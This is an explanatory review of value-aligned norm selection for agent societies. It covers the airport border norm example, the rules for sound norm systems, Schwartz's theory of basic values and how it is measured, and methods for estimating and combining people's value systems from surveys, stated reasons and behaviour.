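# Choosing norms by shared values and combining the value systems of many people in agent societies

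## Norms, values and the choice of a norm system

A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids an action for anyone in a given role under given conditions. Human societies have norms, as do many societies of software agents, which are programs that act on their own and share an environment with other programs or with people. Somebody has to choose which norms apply, because a society usually cannot adopt all the plausible candidates together. Some contradict each other, and others are redundant. One way to choose is by values, the things that a person or a society considers worth pursuing, such as safety or free movement. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies many interacting agents, call this value-aligned norm selection. The task is to find the set of candidate norms that best serves the values of the society that will live under them.

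Choosing a norm system is hard for two reasons. Norms interact, so they have to be judged together. The members of a society also rank the same values differently, so "the values of the society" are hard to define.

### From traffic rules to values

Early research on norms for agents was about avoiding collisions, not about values. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered mobile robots that share a floor but have different programmers. A single programmer could script all the robots' movements, but no one person controls them all, and each new robot would require a new script. The robots could also negotiate whenever two of them meet, but they might then have to negotiate at every step. As a middle course, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a standing rule, or social law, such as keeping to the right of the path. Every programmer obeys it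 and can count on the others to do the same.

They applied the idea to robots on a grid of n rows and n columns. If the robots cannot sense each other, a law that keeps them all moving along a single loop covering the whole grid still prevents every collision. However, a robot may then need on the order of n² steps to reach a point close by, and the law leaves its programmer no choice of route. If the robots can see one square ahead, a law with one-way lanes and first-come, first-served junctions also prevents collisions while allowing close to optimal routes.

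In Shoham and Tennenholtz's general definition, a law is useful if an agent that obeys it can plan its way from any state in a chosen set to any other state in that set, whatever the other agents lawfully do. The same trade-off applies, because too few restrictions let other agents foil the plan and too many leave the agent without one. Finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The problem becomes tractable if each state allows few moves, the chosen set is small, and the plans between its states are short and predictable.

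Often several laws are useful, and the designer needs a reason to prefer one. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, proposed two criteria, minimality and simplicity. A law is minimal if no other useful law imposes only part of its restrictions, and it is simple if agents need few capabilities to follow it. In their example, several robots move around a ring of stations. The law "always move clockwise" prevents collisions and takes every robot to every station, but it leaves the robots no choice, which may be more restrictive than safety requires. Several minimal laws can exist for the same system, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz note that choosing among them may require an outside criterion.

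In both papers, the designer creates the law off-line, before the system starts, and so must know in advance which states the system can reach. In an open system, where agents come and go, nobody knows this. *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) therefore presents IRON, a program that synthesises norms while the system runs. In a traffic scenario, IRON detects conflicts, such as a crash at a junction, and adds norms to prevent similar ones. It later switches off norms that prove ineffective or unnecessary, and merges narrow norms into broader ones. It still found effective norms when agents violated them up to 50% of the time. In work on norm emergence, there is no designer, and a shared norm arises from the agents' repeated interactions.

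Designers of norm systems already had many goals, including conflict avoidance, compactness, stability and liberality, which means respect for the agents' autonomy (Serramia Amoros, 2021, *Value-aligned norm selection*). *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) added moral values to these goals. In its model, a regulator weighs how many of the candidate norms a set represents, what the set costs and which values it supports. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) also took into account how far each norm promotes each value.

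### Seven norms for an airport border

The standard example in this work is an airport border. In the version in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020), a country has seven candidate norms and two values.

| Norm | Content | Value it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | permits everyone to cross freely | free movement |
| n2 | obliges everyone to show an ID | safety |
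| n3 | obliges everyone to show a passport | safety |
| n4 | obliges everyone to pass a security check | safety |
| n5 | obliges everyone to fill in a customs form | safety |
| n6 | obliges foreigners to fill in a customs form | safety |
| n7 | obliges locals to fill in a customs form | safety |

Each norm is a pair ⟨φ, θ(ρ, a)⟩, where φ is the condition under which the norm applies, θ is an operator (obligation, permission or prohibition), ρ is the role of the people it addresses, and a is the action. For instance, the passport norm n3 is ⟨∅, Obl(all, show passport)⟩, where the empty condition means that the obligation always holds. A norm system is the set of norms that the country puts in force. Any subset of the candidate norms can be a norm system, so seven candidates yield 2⁷ = 128 norm systems, including the empty one.

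The simplest value system is a set of values and a ranking of them. Two values can be ranked in three ways: free movement above safety, safety above free movement, or a tie. (Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues had ruled out ties.) Other versions use numerical weights instead of a ranking. The ranking or weights express the value preferences of a person or a society.

People can rank values in the same way and still disagree about which actions serve them. Two travellers may both put safety first, but one believes that passport checks make an airport safer and the other thinks they are useless. They share value preferences but differ in value interpretation, their view of how far an action serves or harms a given value. Serramia Amoros criticises earlier formal work for treating values as mere labels, and builds these judgements into the value system. Each value comes with one judgement of how good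 or bad it is to perform an action and another of how good or bad it is not to perform it. The second is needed because inaction can also harm a value, as when someone comes upon an accident and harms solidarity by doing nothing to help the injured.

A ranking is total, meaning that for any two values, either one ranks higher or they tie. Real values may not fit such a ranking. Values are incommensurable if no common scale measures them, so that nobody can state, for example, how many minutes of waiting a given gain in safety is worth. Options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Incommensurable values need not make options incomparable, since a border that is both safer and freer than another is better whatever the rate of exchange between safety and freedom.

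The last column of the table shows which value each norm promotes, or serves. A norm can also demote, or harm, a value. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar give the example of a norm that obliges a senior official to report meetings, which promotes transparency and demotes security. The border example leaves out demotion. A queue at passport control somewhat restricts travellers' free movement, but the calculation includes only n3's benefit to safety.

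### Which norm systems are sound

Most of the 128 norm systems make no sense as regulations. Three relations between norms explain why.

Two norms are exclusive if they cannot be in force together. At the border, n1 excludes each of the other six, since a country cannot let everyone cross freely and also require something of them first. Two norms are substitutable if they are interchangeable. For example, n2 and n3 are substitutable because an ID and a passport are alternative travel documents, so checking both would be redundant. One norm is more general than another if it covers everything that the other covers. The customs form for everyone, n5, is more general than the form for foreigners, n6, and the form for locals, n7. These norms differ in the role they apply to, whereas those in the traffic scenario of Morales and colleagues differ in their condition. There, a norm that requires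 a driver to stop for cars to the left and in front is more general than one that applies only when there is also a third car on the right.

In a sound norm system, no two norms conflict or make each other redundant. It therefore contains no exclusive pair, no substitutable pair, and no norm together with a more general version of itself. Serramia and colleagues add that if a norm has more than one immediate special case, a sound system may not contain all of them. For example, neither n6 nor n7 covers the other, but together they have the same effect as n5, obliging both foreigners and locals to fill in the form.

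These rules make it possible to count the sound systems. If n1 is in, everything else is out, which leaves {n1} alone. If n1 is out, the remaining choices are independent of each other:

- an ID check, a passport check or neither (3 ways);
- a security check or none (2 ways);
- a customs form for everyone, for foreigners, for locals or for nobody (4 ways).

That makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 systems, including the empty one, and {n1} brings the total to 25 out of 128. Only seven of the 25 are complete, meaning that no further norm can be added. One is {n1}. The other six each combine a document check, the security check and one version of the customs form, for example {n2, n4, n5} or {n3, n4, n6}. The country therefore has to choose between an open border and some form of controlled border.

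Soundness depends entirely on the declared relations between norms, and no later calculation corrects a missing one. In the earlier five-norm border example of Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, free crossing excludes the passport check and the form for everyone, but not the form for locals. A system that lets all passengers cross without further action and also obliges locals to fill in a form therefore counts as sound, though a local traveller would find it contradictory. In the seven-norm border example, the same omission for n6 and n7 would raise the number of sound systems from 25 to 27.

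Serramia and colleagues also tie the relations between norms to the values the norms promote. A general norm must promote every value that its special cases promote, which is reasonable. Two exclusive norms must not promote the same value. The border example satisfies this second condition, because n1 promotes free movement and the six norms exclusive with it promote safety, but many real choices would violate it. For example, two screening procedures can be incompatible even though both make an airport safer.

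### The problem, and who solves it

Given the candidate norms, their relations, the values each norm promotes and a value system, the selection problem is to find a sound norm system that serves the value system at least as well as any other sound one. The guiding principle is that a norm system is better the more preferred the values it promotes. This principle doesn't settle whether many norms that serve a lower-ranked value outweigh a few that serve a higher-ranked one, and methods that answer this differently can pick different norm systems from the same ranking of values.

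With seven norms, an official could check all 128 sets by hand, but each additional norm doubles the number of sets. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues give the example of Madrid's participation portal, which hosted more than two thousand proposals from residents. They also prove that the search is NP-hard even if the regulator ignores values and only wants as many norms as possible. The proof represents each norm as a point in a network and each exclusive pair as a line between two points. Finding the largest conflict-free set of norms then means finding the largest set of points with no lines between them, a problem with no known fast general method.

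Different approaches give the choice of norms to different parties. For Shoham and Tennenholtz, the system's designer chooses. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues have in mind a regulatory authority, possibly one that invites proposals from citizens, as Reykjavik and Barcelona have done. Where norms emerge, the agents themselves choose. Value-aligned selection normally assumes a single decision maker. Serramia and colleagues require this person to know the candidate norms, their relations, the values they promote and how the society ranks those values. Each candidate must also be acceptable on its own. Because the method only picks from the listed candidates, whoever draws up the list holds much of the power.

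The society's ranking of values is the largest of these assumptions, and replacing it with evidence takes several steps. Someone must first list the values at stake, which at a border might include privacy as well as safety and free movement. They must then find out how each person understands and ranks those values. A customs officer and a commuter who crosses every day are unlikely to agree, so someone must also combine their value systems into a single consensus value system. The decision maker needs this consensus before scoring the candidate norms and selecting a sound set.

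The chosen norm system needs to be checked more than once. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, describe values as motives from within and norms as motives from outside, which an organisation usually specifies. Norms that fit members' values at first can stop fitting them as people join and leave and their priorities change. A vaccination requirement, for example, may remain after the pandemic that justified it has ended. The organisation can then revise its norms, or the members can reconsider their values. Ajmeri and colleagues judge that researchers have still largely not explored how to model this relationship computationally so as to bring norms and values back into line.

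## Choosing the list of values, with Schwartz's theory as the usual source

The border example takes two values, safety and free movement, as given. A regulator with a real border needs a reason to choose those two and leave out others. The regulator can start from a list that psychologists have drawn up and tested. The usual choice is the theory of basic human values developed by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

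### Ten values on a circle

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. Values are more general than norms, which concern specific actions.

Schwartz derives his ten values from three requirements: individuals have biological needs, people have to coordinate with each other, and groups have to survive. Conformity, for example, is a value because people can interact smoothly and groups can last only if individuals hold back impulses that would hurt others. All societies face these requirements, so Schwartz expects people everywhere to recognise the values.

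| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| self-direction | thinking and acting independently | openness to change |
| stimulation | excitement, novelty and challenge | openness to change |
| hedonism | pleasure for oneself | openness to change and self-enhancement |
| achievement | success by social standards | self-enhancement |
| power | status, and control over people and resources | self-enhancement |
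| security | safety and stability of society, relationships and self | conservation |
| conformity | not upsetting others or breaking social rules | conservation |
| tradition | respect for the customs of a culture or religion | conservation |
| benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to | self-transcendence |
| universalism | tolerance and protection for all people and nature | self-transcendence |

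The rows follow a circle, so universalism at the bottom is next to self-direction at the top. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together. For instance, seeking personal success often brings authority over others, so it serves both achievement and power. Values far apart on the circle tend to conflict, as when seeking novelty undermines old customs. Of the four groups, openness to change is opposed to conservation, and self-enhancement to self-transcendence.

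Researchers in 18 countries added values that they thought were missing from Schwartz's survey. The additions correlated with the existing ten values as expected, and none pointed to an eleventh. Schwartz concedes that no test can settle whether the list is complete.

Schwartz regards the circle of values as a continuum, like a colour wheel, which researchers can divide into as many or as few values as they find useful. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into nineteen. It splits six of the original ten values and adds humility and "face", the protection of one's public image. Security, for example, becomes personal and societal security, and self-direction becomes freedom of thought and freedom of action.

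A finer list of values can matter for norms. Schwartz and his co-authors cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which the importance people gave to societal security strongly predicted whether they saw immigration as harmful, while the importance they gave to personal security did not predict it at all. A border authority that asks travellers only about "safety" would mix these two concerns.

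### Measuring value preferences

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures value preferences indirectly. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them. One item for hedonism, for instance, describes someone who finds it important to have a good time. The word "value" never appears, which helps respondents who have never put their values into words.

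PVQ-21 has 21 items for the ten values. The European Social Survey used it in its first eleven rounds. The revised version, PVQ-RR, has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values. Respondents answer each PVQ-RR item on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

The longer version, PVQ-RR, is more reliable than PVQ-21. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares the two using Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to items for the same value agree more closely. Alpha averages 0.77 over the ten values for PVQ-RR and 0.57 for PVQ-21.

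The short version also does not always separate neighbouring values. Maps of the answers separated all ten values in 79% of samples, but Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) acknowledge that factor analysis of the European data, which tests whether a model with separate values fits the answers, could distinguish only seven. A designer who takes ten separate weights from PVQ-21 data may therefore be claiming more precision than the data support. The European Social Survey has since replaced PVQ-21 with a 20-item scale, starting with its twelfth round in 2025–26. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, warn that scores on the old and new scales are not directly comparable.

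People also use the answer scale differently, with some saying that nearly every portrait resembles them and others that few do. Researchers correct for this by centring the scores. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of people who chatted with a language model, defines a person's centred PVQ-RR score for a value as their average answer on that value's items minus their average answer on all 57 items.

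| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 57 answers | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Societal security: answers | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Societal security: centred score | 5.0 − 5.2 = −0.2 | 4.0 − 3.5 = +0.5 |
| Freedom of action: answers | 6, 6, 6 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Freedom of action: centred score | 6.0 − 5.2 = +0.8 | 3.0 − 3.5 = −0.5 |

Ana's raw rating for societal security is higher than Ben's, but she gives high ratings to almost everything. Her rating for security is slightly below her own average, whereas Ben's is above his, so security has a higher priority for Ben. Centring subtracts the same number from all of a person's scores, so it does not change the order of that person's values. It matters when comparing people or combining their scores.

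Each person's nineteen centred scores add up to zero, so some are normally negative. A negative score means only that the value matters less to the person than their average value. Ben answered 3, meaning that a person who prizes freedom of action is "a little like" him, but his centred score is −0.5. If a designer used centred scores directly as weights, a norm that promotes freedom of action would count as a loss for Ben.

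### How well the theory holds across cultures

Schwartz and his co-authors first tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries. They turned the answers into maps on which items lie close together if the same people tend to rate them highly. In 80% of the 15 samples, at least 17 of the 19 values had their own region on the map. The order around the circle was largely as predicted, except that benevolence and universalism swapped places. *The number of distinct basic values and their structure assessed by PVQ-40* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2012) reports the same swap among 10,439 people in Poland. Both values belong to self-transcendence, so the swap leaves the four groups intact.

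The later study by Schwartz and Cieciuch covered 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. On the map for all groups combined, the nineteen values lay in exactly the order that the theory by then predicted. All 49 groups matched the combined map well along one axis, but only 40 did along the other, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match it.

The questionnaire worked least well for self-enhancement. People clearly distinguished between achievement, power over people and power over resources in only about half of the groups, and the distinction tended to be weaker in less developed countries. The three humility items were acceptably reliable in only four groups.

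Most of the samples were convenience samples, and the statistical tests did not support comparing average scores between groups of people. A designer can compare how two countries rank the values, but should not conclude from these data that one country cares more about security than the other. Much of the evidence also comes from Schwartz's own papers, so tests by other researchers are useful. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that PVQ-RR, given to 9,590 people in China, measured the nineteen values and the four groups of values consistently.

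People who share the circle can still disagree about which values matter most. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared the order of the ten values in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, and in samples of teachers from 56 nations and students from 54. On average, benevolence came first in all three sets, with self-direction and universalism close behind, and power came last. They also correlated each nation's average ratings with those of the other nations in its set, and the median correlation was at least 0.90 in every set. Rank orders agreed less closely among students, with a median of 0.82. The black African samples differed most. They put conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction, as did the students in Fiji and the Philippines.

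These are correlations between national averages. Schwartz and Bardi note that individuals within a society have quite different priorities, so a regulator in any of these countries would still have to combine the value systems of people who disagree.

### What an agent designer gains

Schwartz's list gives designers a shared vocabulary. If one team writes "safety", another "order" and a third "protection", it is unclear whether their agents serve the same value. Researchers can also use Schwartz's terms to compare people and machines. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) marks questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, as counting for or against one or more of the ten values. It then uses the answers of 106 language models to place each model on the same ten dimensions as human respondents.

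Existing surveys can also provide a first estimate of a population's value preferences before anyone runs a new one.

The circle can also be used to check consistency. At the border, safety corresponds roughly to societal security, which belongs to the conservation group, and free movement to freedom of action, which belongs to the opposed group, openness to change. If a regulator records that the security check n4 promotes both, the entry needs explaining. It may still be correct, for instance if a check before departure spares travellers a longer one on arrival. The circle cannot prove the entry wrong, because it describes which goals people find hard to pursue together, not the effects of particular norms. Schwartz and his co-authors also caution that the distances around the circle may be unequal, so values drawn opposite each other are not necessarily those most in conflict.

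How finely the designer divides the circle also affects norm selection. Serramia and colleagues require that two exclusive norms never promote the same value. If the designer uses only the four groups as values, many exclusive norms will promote the same group and break this condition. This happens less often with nineteen values.

Some agent models include Schwartz's circular arrangement of values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by Karanik and colleagues in which an agent's value system combines the importance it gives to each value with Schwartz's account of how the values interact. Such an agent treats security and stimulation as related values.

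### Whether language models show the circle

A designer can also give Schwartz's values to an agent through a prompt. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, told seven language models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, or another of the ten values. The models then answered the 40-item version of the PVQ, and the researchers combined the answers into simulated populations. All seven models reproduced the circle, with a similarity to human data of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

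According to research that Yehudai and colleagues cite, up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. The simulated populations resembled humans most when a model without any value prompt represented these people.

This is weak evidence that the models have anything like human motives. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) offers the simpler explanation that a model prompted with one value also gives high scores to the neighbouring values, which makes neighbours correlate. The wording of the questionnaire alone may even produce the pattern. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) recovered Schwartz's dimensions from the text of the PVQ-RR items about as well as from human answers.

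Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested whether questionnaire answers match what models tend to write. They gave eight open models the questionnaires PVQ-40 and PVQ-21. They also measured how likely each model was to answer real users' questions with replies that earlier tests with people had linked to particular values. The value rankings from the two questionnaires correlated with each other at 0.74 on average, but with the rankings from replies at only about 0.3. People's questionnaire answers, by contrast, did help predict which replies they identified with.

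Song and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the questionnaire items, which make the tested value obvious. A model can recognise the value and give a socially desirable answer. When the researchers reworded the items to hide the value, the models answered less consistently. A designer should therefore not rely on a questionnaire alone to find out which values an agent will act on.

Sorting tasks, unlike ratings, prevent participants from putting everything at the top. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models rank 140 moral statements, with only eight places in the highest category. Some model families matched the human structure much more closely than others. A good overall match could also hide distortions in one part of the circle of values, and rephrasing the prompt changed the results noticeably.

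### Where the list fits norm selection badly

Schwartz aimed to describe what motivates people, not what is morally right, so his list includes hedonism and power, which covers dominance over others. A regulator has to decide whether helping some people to control others should count in a norm's favour. Leaving power out is a moral judgement that cannot be derived from the survey data. Keeping it in gives it some influence on the choice of norms, even though most societies rank it last.

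The questionnaires measure the relative importance of values, which does not by itself support a strict priority among them. A higher score for benevolence than for security does not mean that the smallest gain in benevolence outweighs any loss of security. Schwartz and Cieciuch describe values as affecting behaviour through trade-offs.

The values are also abstract. Schwartz deliberately leaves context out of the questionnaires, and he notes that people's priorities in a particular situation may differ from their general ones. Respondents' circumstances can still affect how they read the questions. When researchers tried out the new European scale in Germany, Ukrainian refugees asked whether to answer as they were before the war or as they were now. One item concerns a strong state that can defend its citizens, and some people commented that it was unclear which state this meant.

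Language models, too, can interpret abstract value terms differently. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked several models to rate how strongly texts supported or opposed each of Schwartz's values, on a scale from −10 to 10. In 48% of cases, the sign of the rating flipped between models. The figure fell to 29% when the models ranked texts against each other instead. A regulator who asks a single model whether a norm promotes or demotes a value may therefore get an answer that another model would reverse.

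Finally, some concerns that matter for particular norms have no entry of their own on the list. Privacy is one, although it is an obvious issue at a border. Health is another, and a regulator weighing a vaccination requirement would need it. Schwartz and his co-authors found that health items had no stable place on the circle, and suggested that health may be a further value whose meaning varies between cultures.

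### Lists for one decision, and other rivals

The alternative is to draw the values from what people write about the decision at hand. In 2021, Liscio and colleagues developed a method for this called Axies. Human annotators read people's explanations of their opinions on a policy, while a language-processing program helps choose which texts they see next. Each annotator lists the values that appear, and the annotators then merge their lists. In the first study, six annotators produced lists for COVID-19 measures and for sustainable energy. Policy experts and crowd workers evaluated the lists, which proved more specific to the context than Schwartz's values and better suited to labelling the values in texts.

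According to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, Liscio and colleagues later made choosing the list of values the first of three steps, followed by estimating people's value systems and combining them.

Moral foundations theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, is another general list. Its common version has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. All five are moral concerns, so the list avoids the problem of power and hedonism. However, none covers independence, so free movement is hard to place. Researchers have also used the theory less than Schwartz's across cultures. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of cross-cultural personality research, found 34 articles that measured Schwartz's values and ten that measured moral foundations.

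Kim and colleagues use both lists and add a list of duties and a list of rights. Some people would count free movement among the rights and would object to weighing it against shorter queues.

A society that includes language models might need its own list of values. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derives five values from such models. Some of these have close counterparts in Schwartz's theory (social responsibility, for example, correlates with benevolence at 0.65), but rationality has none.

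No existing survey covers a list made for one decision, and no circle like Schwartz's shows which of its values conflict. A regulator can partly fix this by labelling each specific value with the closest of Schwartz's. Zheng and colleagues did something similar with their 140 statements, giving each a single main Schwartz value and many of them one or more moral foundations as well. In the border example, "privacy" and "short queues" could keep their own names on the list, each with a Schwartz label that links it to the survey data.

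## Estimating each person's value system

Estimation means finding out how each member of a society ranks and interprets the relevant values. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) make it the second of three steps in value inference, after identifying the values and before aggregating people's value systems.

Researchers traditionally estimate value systems with questionnaires such as Schwartz's. Liscio and colleagues object that the answers are often hypothetical and do not reflect what people do in real life. The alternative is to infer value systems from behaviour, but actions alone are ambiguous. A person who installs solar panels may care about sustainability, saving money, both or neither. Liscio and colleagues therefore recommend using people's actions together with the reasons they give for them.

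### Points and reasons in a Dutch energy survey

Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, estimated individual value systems using data from a Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE), a survey in which citizens divide points among policy options and give their reasons. The PVE took place in April and May 2020 in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, which wanted residents' help with its energy policy. Each of the 1,376 participants had 100 points to divide among six options, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices, giving 3,229 reasons in total.

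| Option | Average points | Points in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| o1: the municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | 30 |
| o2: residents do it themselves | 21.72 | 40 |
| o3: the market decides | 9.39 | 10 |
| o4: large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | 20 |
| o5: energy storage for the whole country | 12.96 | 0 |
| o6: becoming a major energy supplier | 4.71 | 0 |

Four annotators marked the words in the reasons that expressed values, and agreed on a list of 18 values. Siebert and colleagues kept the five that appeared at least 250 times. One of them, leadership, means that some person or organisation is clearly in charge.

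The next step is a value-option matrix, which marks each value as relevant (1) or not relevant (0) to each option. Everyone starts with the same matrix. A value counts as relevant to an option if at least 20 of all the participants' reasons for that option mention it. The matrix below, with the number of mentions in brackets, is from *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024), which extends the study.

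| Value | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 | o5 | o6 | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cost-effectiveness | 1 (90) | 1 (85) | 1 (102) | 1 (85) | 1 (89) | 1 (58) | 100 |
| nature and landscape | 1 (50) | 1 (29) | 0 (11) | 1 (269) | 1 (27) | 1 (47) | 90 |
| leadership | 1 (349) | 1 (40) | 1 (42) | 0 (13) | 0 (11) | 0 (3) | 80 |
| cooperation | 1 (80) | 1 (131) | 1 (35) | 0 (17) | 0 (13) | 1 (31) | 80 |
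| self-determination | 1 (35) | 1 (305) | 0 (7) | 0 (8) | 1 (20) | 0 (16) | 70 |

A value's score for a person is the sum of the points the person gave to the options for which the value is relevant. In the example, the person divides their points 30, 40, 10, 20, 0, 0. Nature and landscape is relevant to every option except o3, so it scores 30 + 40 + 20 = 90. When the values are ranked by score, cost-effectiveness is first, leadership and cooperation are tied for third, and self-determination is last.

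This calculation is flawed because cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options, so it scores 100 however people divide their points. Every participant therefore ranks it first or tied for first if we use only their choices.

### Correcting the matrix for each person

The shared matrix describes the participants as a group, so one person's reasons may contradict it. When they do, Siebert and colleagues give priority to the reasons. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deliberating. Someone who never mentions privacy when discussing choices that affect it is unlikely to value it.

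Three corrections put this into practice. The numbers show what each would do on its own to the person in the example.

- MO compares the reasons given for different options. Suppose the person supports o1 with leadership and o2 with self-determination. The matrix marks both values as relevant to both options, so one reason implies that leadership matters more and the other implies the opposite. MO makes self-determination irrelevant to o1 and leadership irrelevant to o2. Both values then score 40.
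- MC compares reasons with choices. Suppose the person gives only one reason, self-determination, for o2. The ranking from choices places the other four values higher, so MC makes all four irrelevant to o2. Each loses 40 points, and self-determination, still at 70, moves from last place to first.
- TB breaks ties. If some reason mentions cooperation and none mentions leadership, cooperation moves ahead of leadership.

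Siebert and colleagues also combine the corrections in the order MO, MC, TB. This produces a corrected matrix and a ranking for each person. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) treat the matrix as the person's value interpretation and the ranking as their value preferences. Together with the lists of values and options, these make up a value system. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) also starts from value systems estimated from this survey.

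A matrix of zeros and ones cannot record that an option harms a value, and the annotators marked only values that supported a choice. Lera-Leri and colleagues use a scale from −1 (demotes) to 1 (promotes) for data from the European Values Study (EVS), a large repeated survey of values in European countries, and treat each country as an individual. They score how divorce affects religiosity using religious respondents' opinions of divorce, which gives 0.53 for Denmark and −0.50 for Georgia. This is a loose measure of value interpretation, because a positive score is supposed to mean that divorce promotes religiosity, and the Danish score shows only that religious Danes tend to accept divorce.

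### How well the estimates match human judges

To test the methods, Siebert and colleagues asked two evaluators who knew the survey to read participants' points and reasons and judge which of two values mattered more to each participant. The evaluators did not know how the methods worked. The pairs of values came from rankings on which the methods disagreed.

The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons and reached a verdict in 766. Both gave a verdict on the same pair 269 times but agreed in only 122 of these cases (45%). Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.247.

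On the pairs where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Just counting how often each value appears in a person's reasons did almost as well, while MO by itself did slightly worse than choices alone. So nearly all of the improvement comes from reading the reasons rather than from the rules for combining them with the points.

The evaluators are also an imperfect standard. They read the same reasons that the methods use, so the test shows that the methods produce rankings similar to an informed reader's, not that they recover what participants value. If two informed readers disagree on most pairs, the material may often contain too little information to determine a ranking.

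The results also depend on small decisions. The 2022 paper reported a ratio of 3.31 instead of 2.64. Its matrix marked cooperation as relevant to o4, although only 17 reasons mention it, fewer than the threshold of 20. With that one cell changed, cooperation in the example would score 100 and tie for first instead of coming third. The choice of method matters even more. When averaged over the participants, the ranking based on choices alone puts cost-effectiveness first and leadership last, whereas the ranking based on reasons alone puts leadership first.

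Many participants also wrote too little. The corrections can't be applied to the 500 people who gave no reasons, so their estimates are just the group's matrix applied to their points. Counting mentions is no better for these people, because it leaves all five values tied.

### Reading the reasons with language models

Human annotation is slow, so Liscio and colleagues trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model, to label the values in the reasons. It reached an F1 score of 0.64, where 1 would mean that it missed no labels and added no wrong ones. They then used the Kemeny distance to measure how much the rankings changed when the model's labels replaced the human ones. This distance adds 2 for each pair of values in opposite order and 1 for each pair tied in only one of the rankings, so reversing all five values gives 20. The average distance was 1.88, or slightly less than one swapped pair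 per person. That figure is optimistic because the model labelled the same reasons it was trained on.

The distance between a person's ranking from choices and their ranking from reasons was much larger, averaging 8.0. Liscio and colleagues proposed that software agents should first question the people with the largest distances, since their answers might correct the biggest errors. In a simulation that used the existing annotations as the answers, this worked no better than choosing people at random. The method tended to select people who had written few reasons. Their rankings from reasons are mostly ties, which puts them far from any strict ranking, so a large distance often reflects missing data rather than a real conflict.

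More recent research gives language models a larger role. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a model to rate which of Schwartz's values a text expresses. It notes that even trained annotators agree only moderately on this task, and cites findings that models' labels match the human consensus better than individual annotators' labels do. These findings support using models as annotators, but they don't show that the consensus reading of a text is what its writer meant. Kim and colleagues also found that models often disagree even on whether a text supports or opposes a value.

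### Learning value systems from behaviour

Often people leave only a record of what they did, with no written reasons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues estimate value systems from such records in two tasks. The first is to learn what each value means in a given setting, by finding a function that scores how well any course of action serves it. The second is to learn how much weight a particular agent gives each value.

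In their example, a driver chooses between two routes. The scores are negative because they represent costs in time and fuel.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| city centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, yet takes the slower highway because the fuel saved makes up for the lost time. A driver who ranked efficiency strictly first would go through the city. The weights also depend on the units. If the time unit were half as long, the efficiency scores would double and the totals would be −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the highway, so the same weights would favour the city.

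To learn what a value means, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapt preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a scoring function from comparisons. Experts compare two courses of action, A and B, on one value at a time. Each comparison is a number between 0 and 1:

y = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

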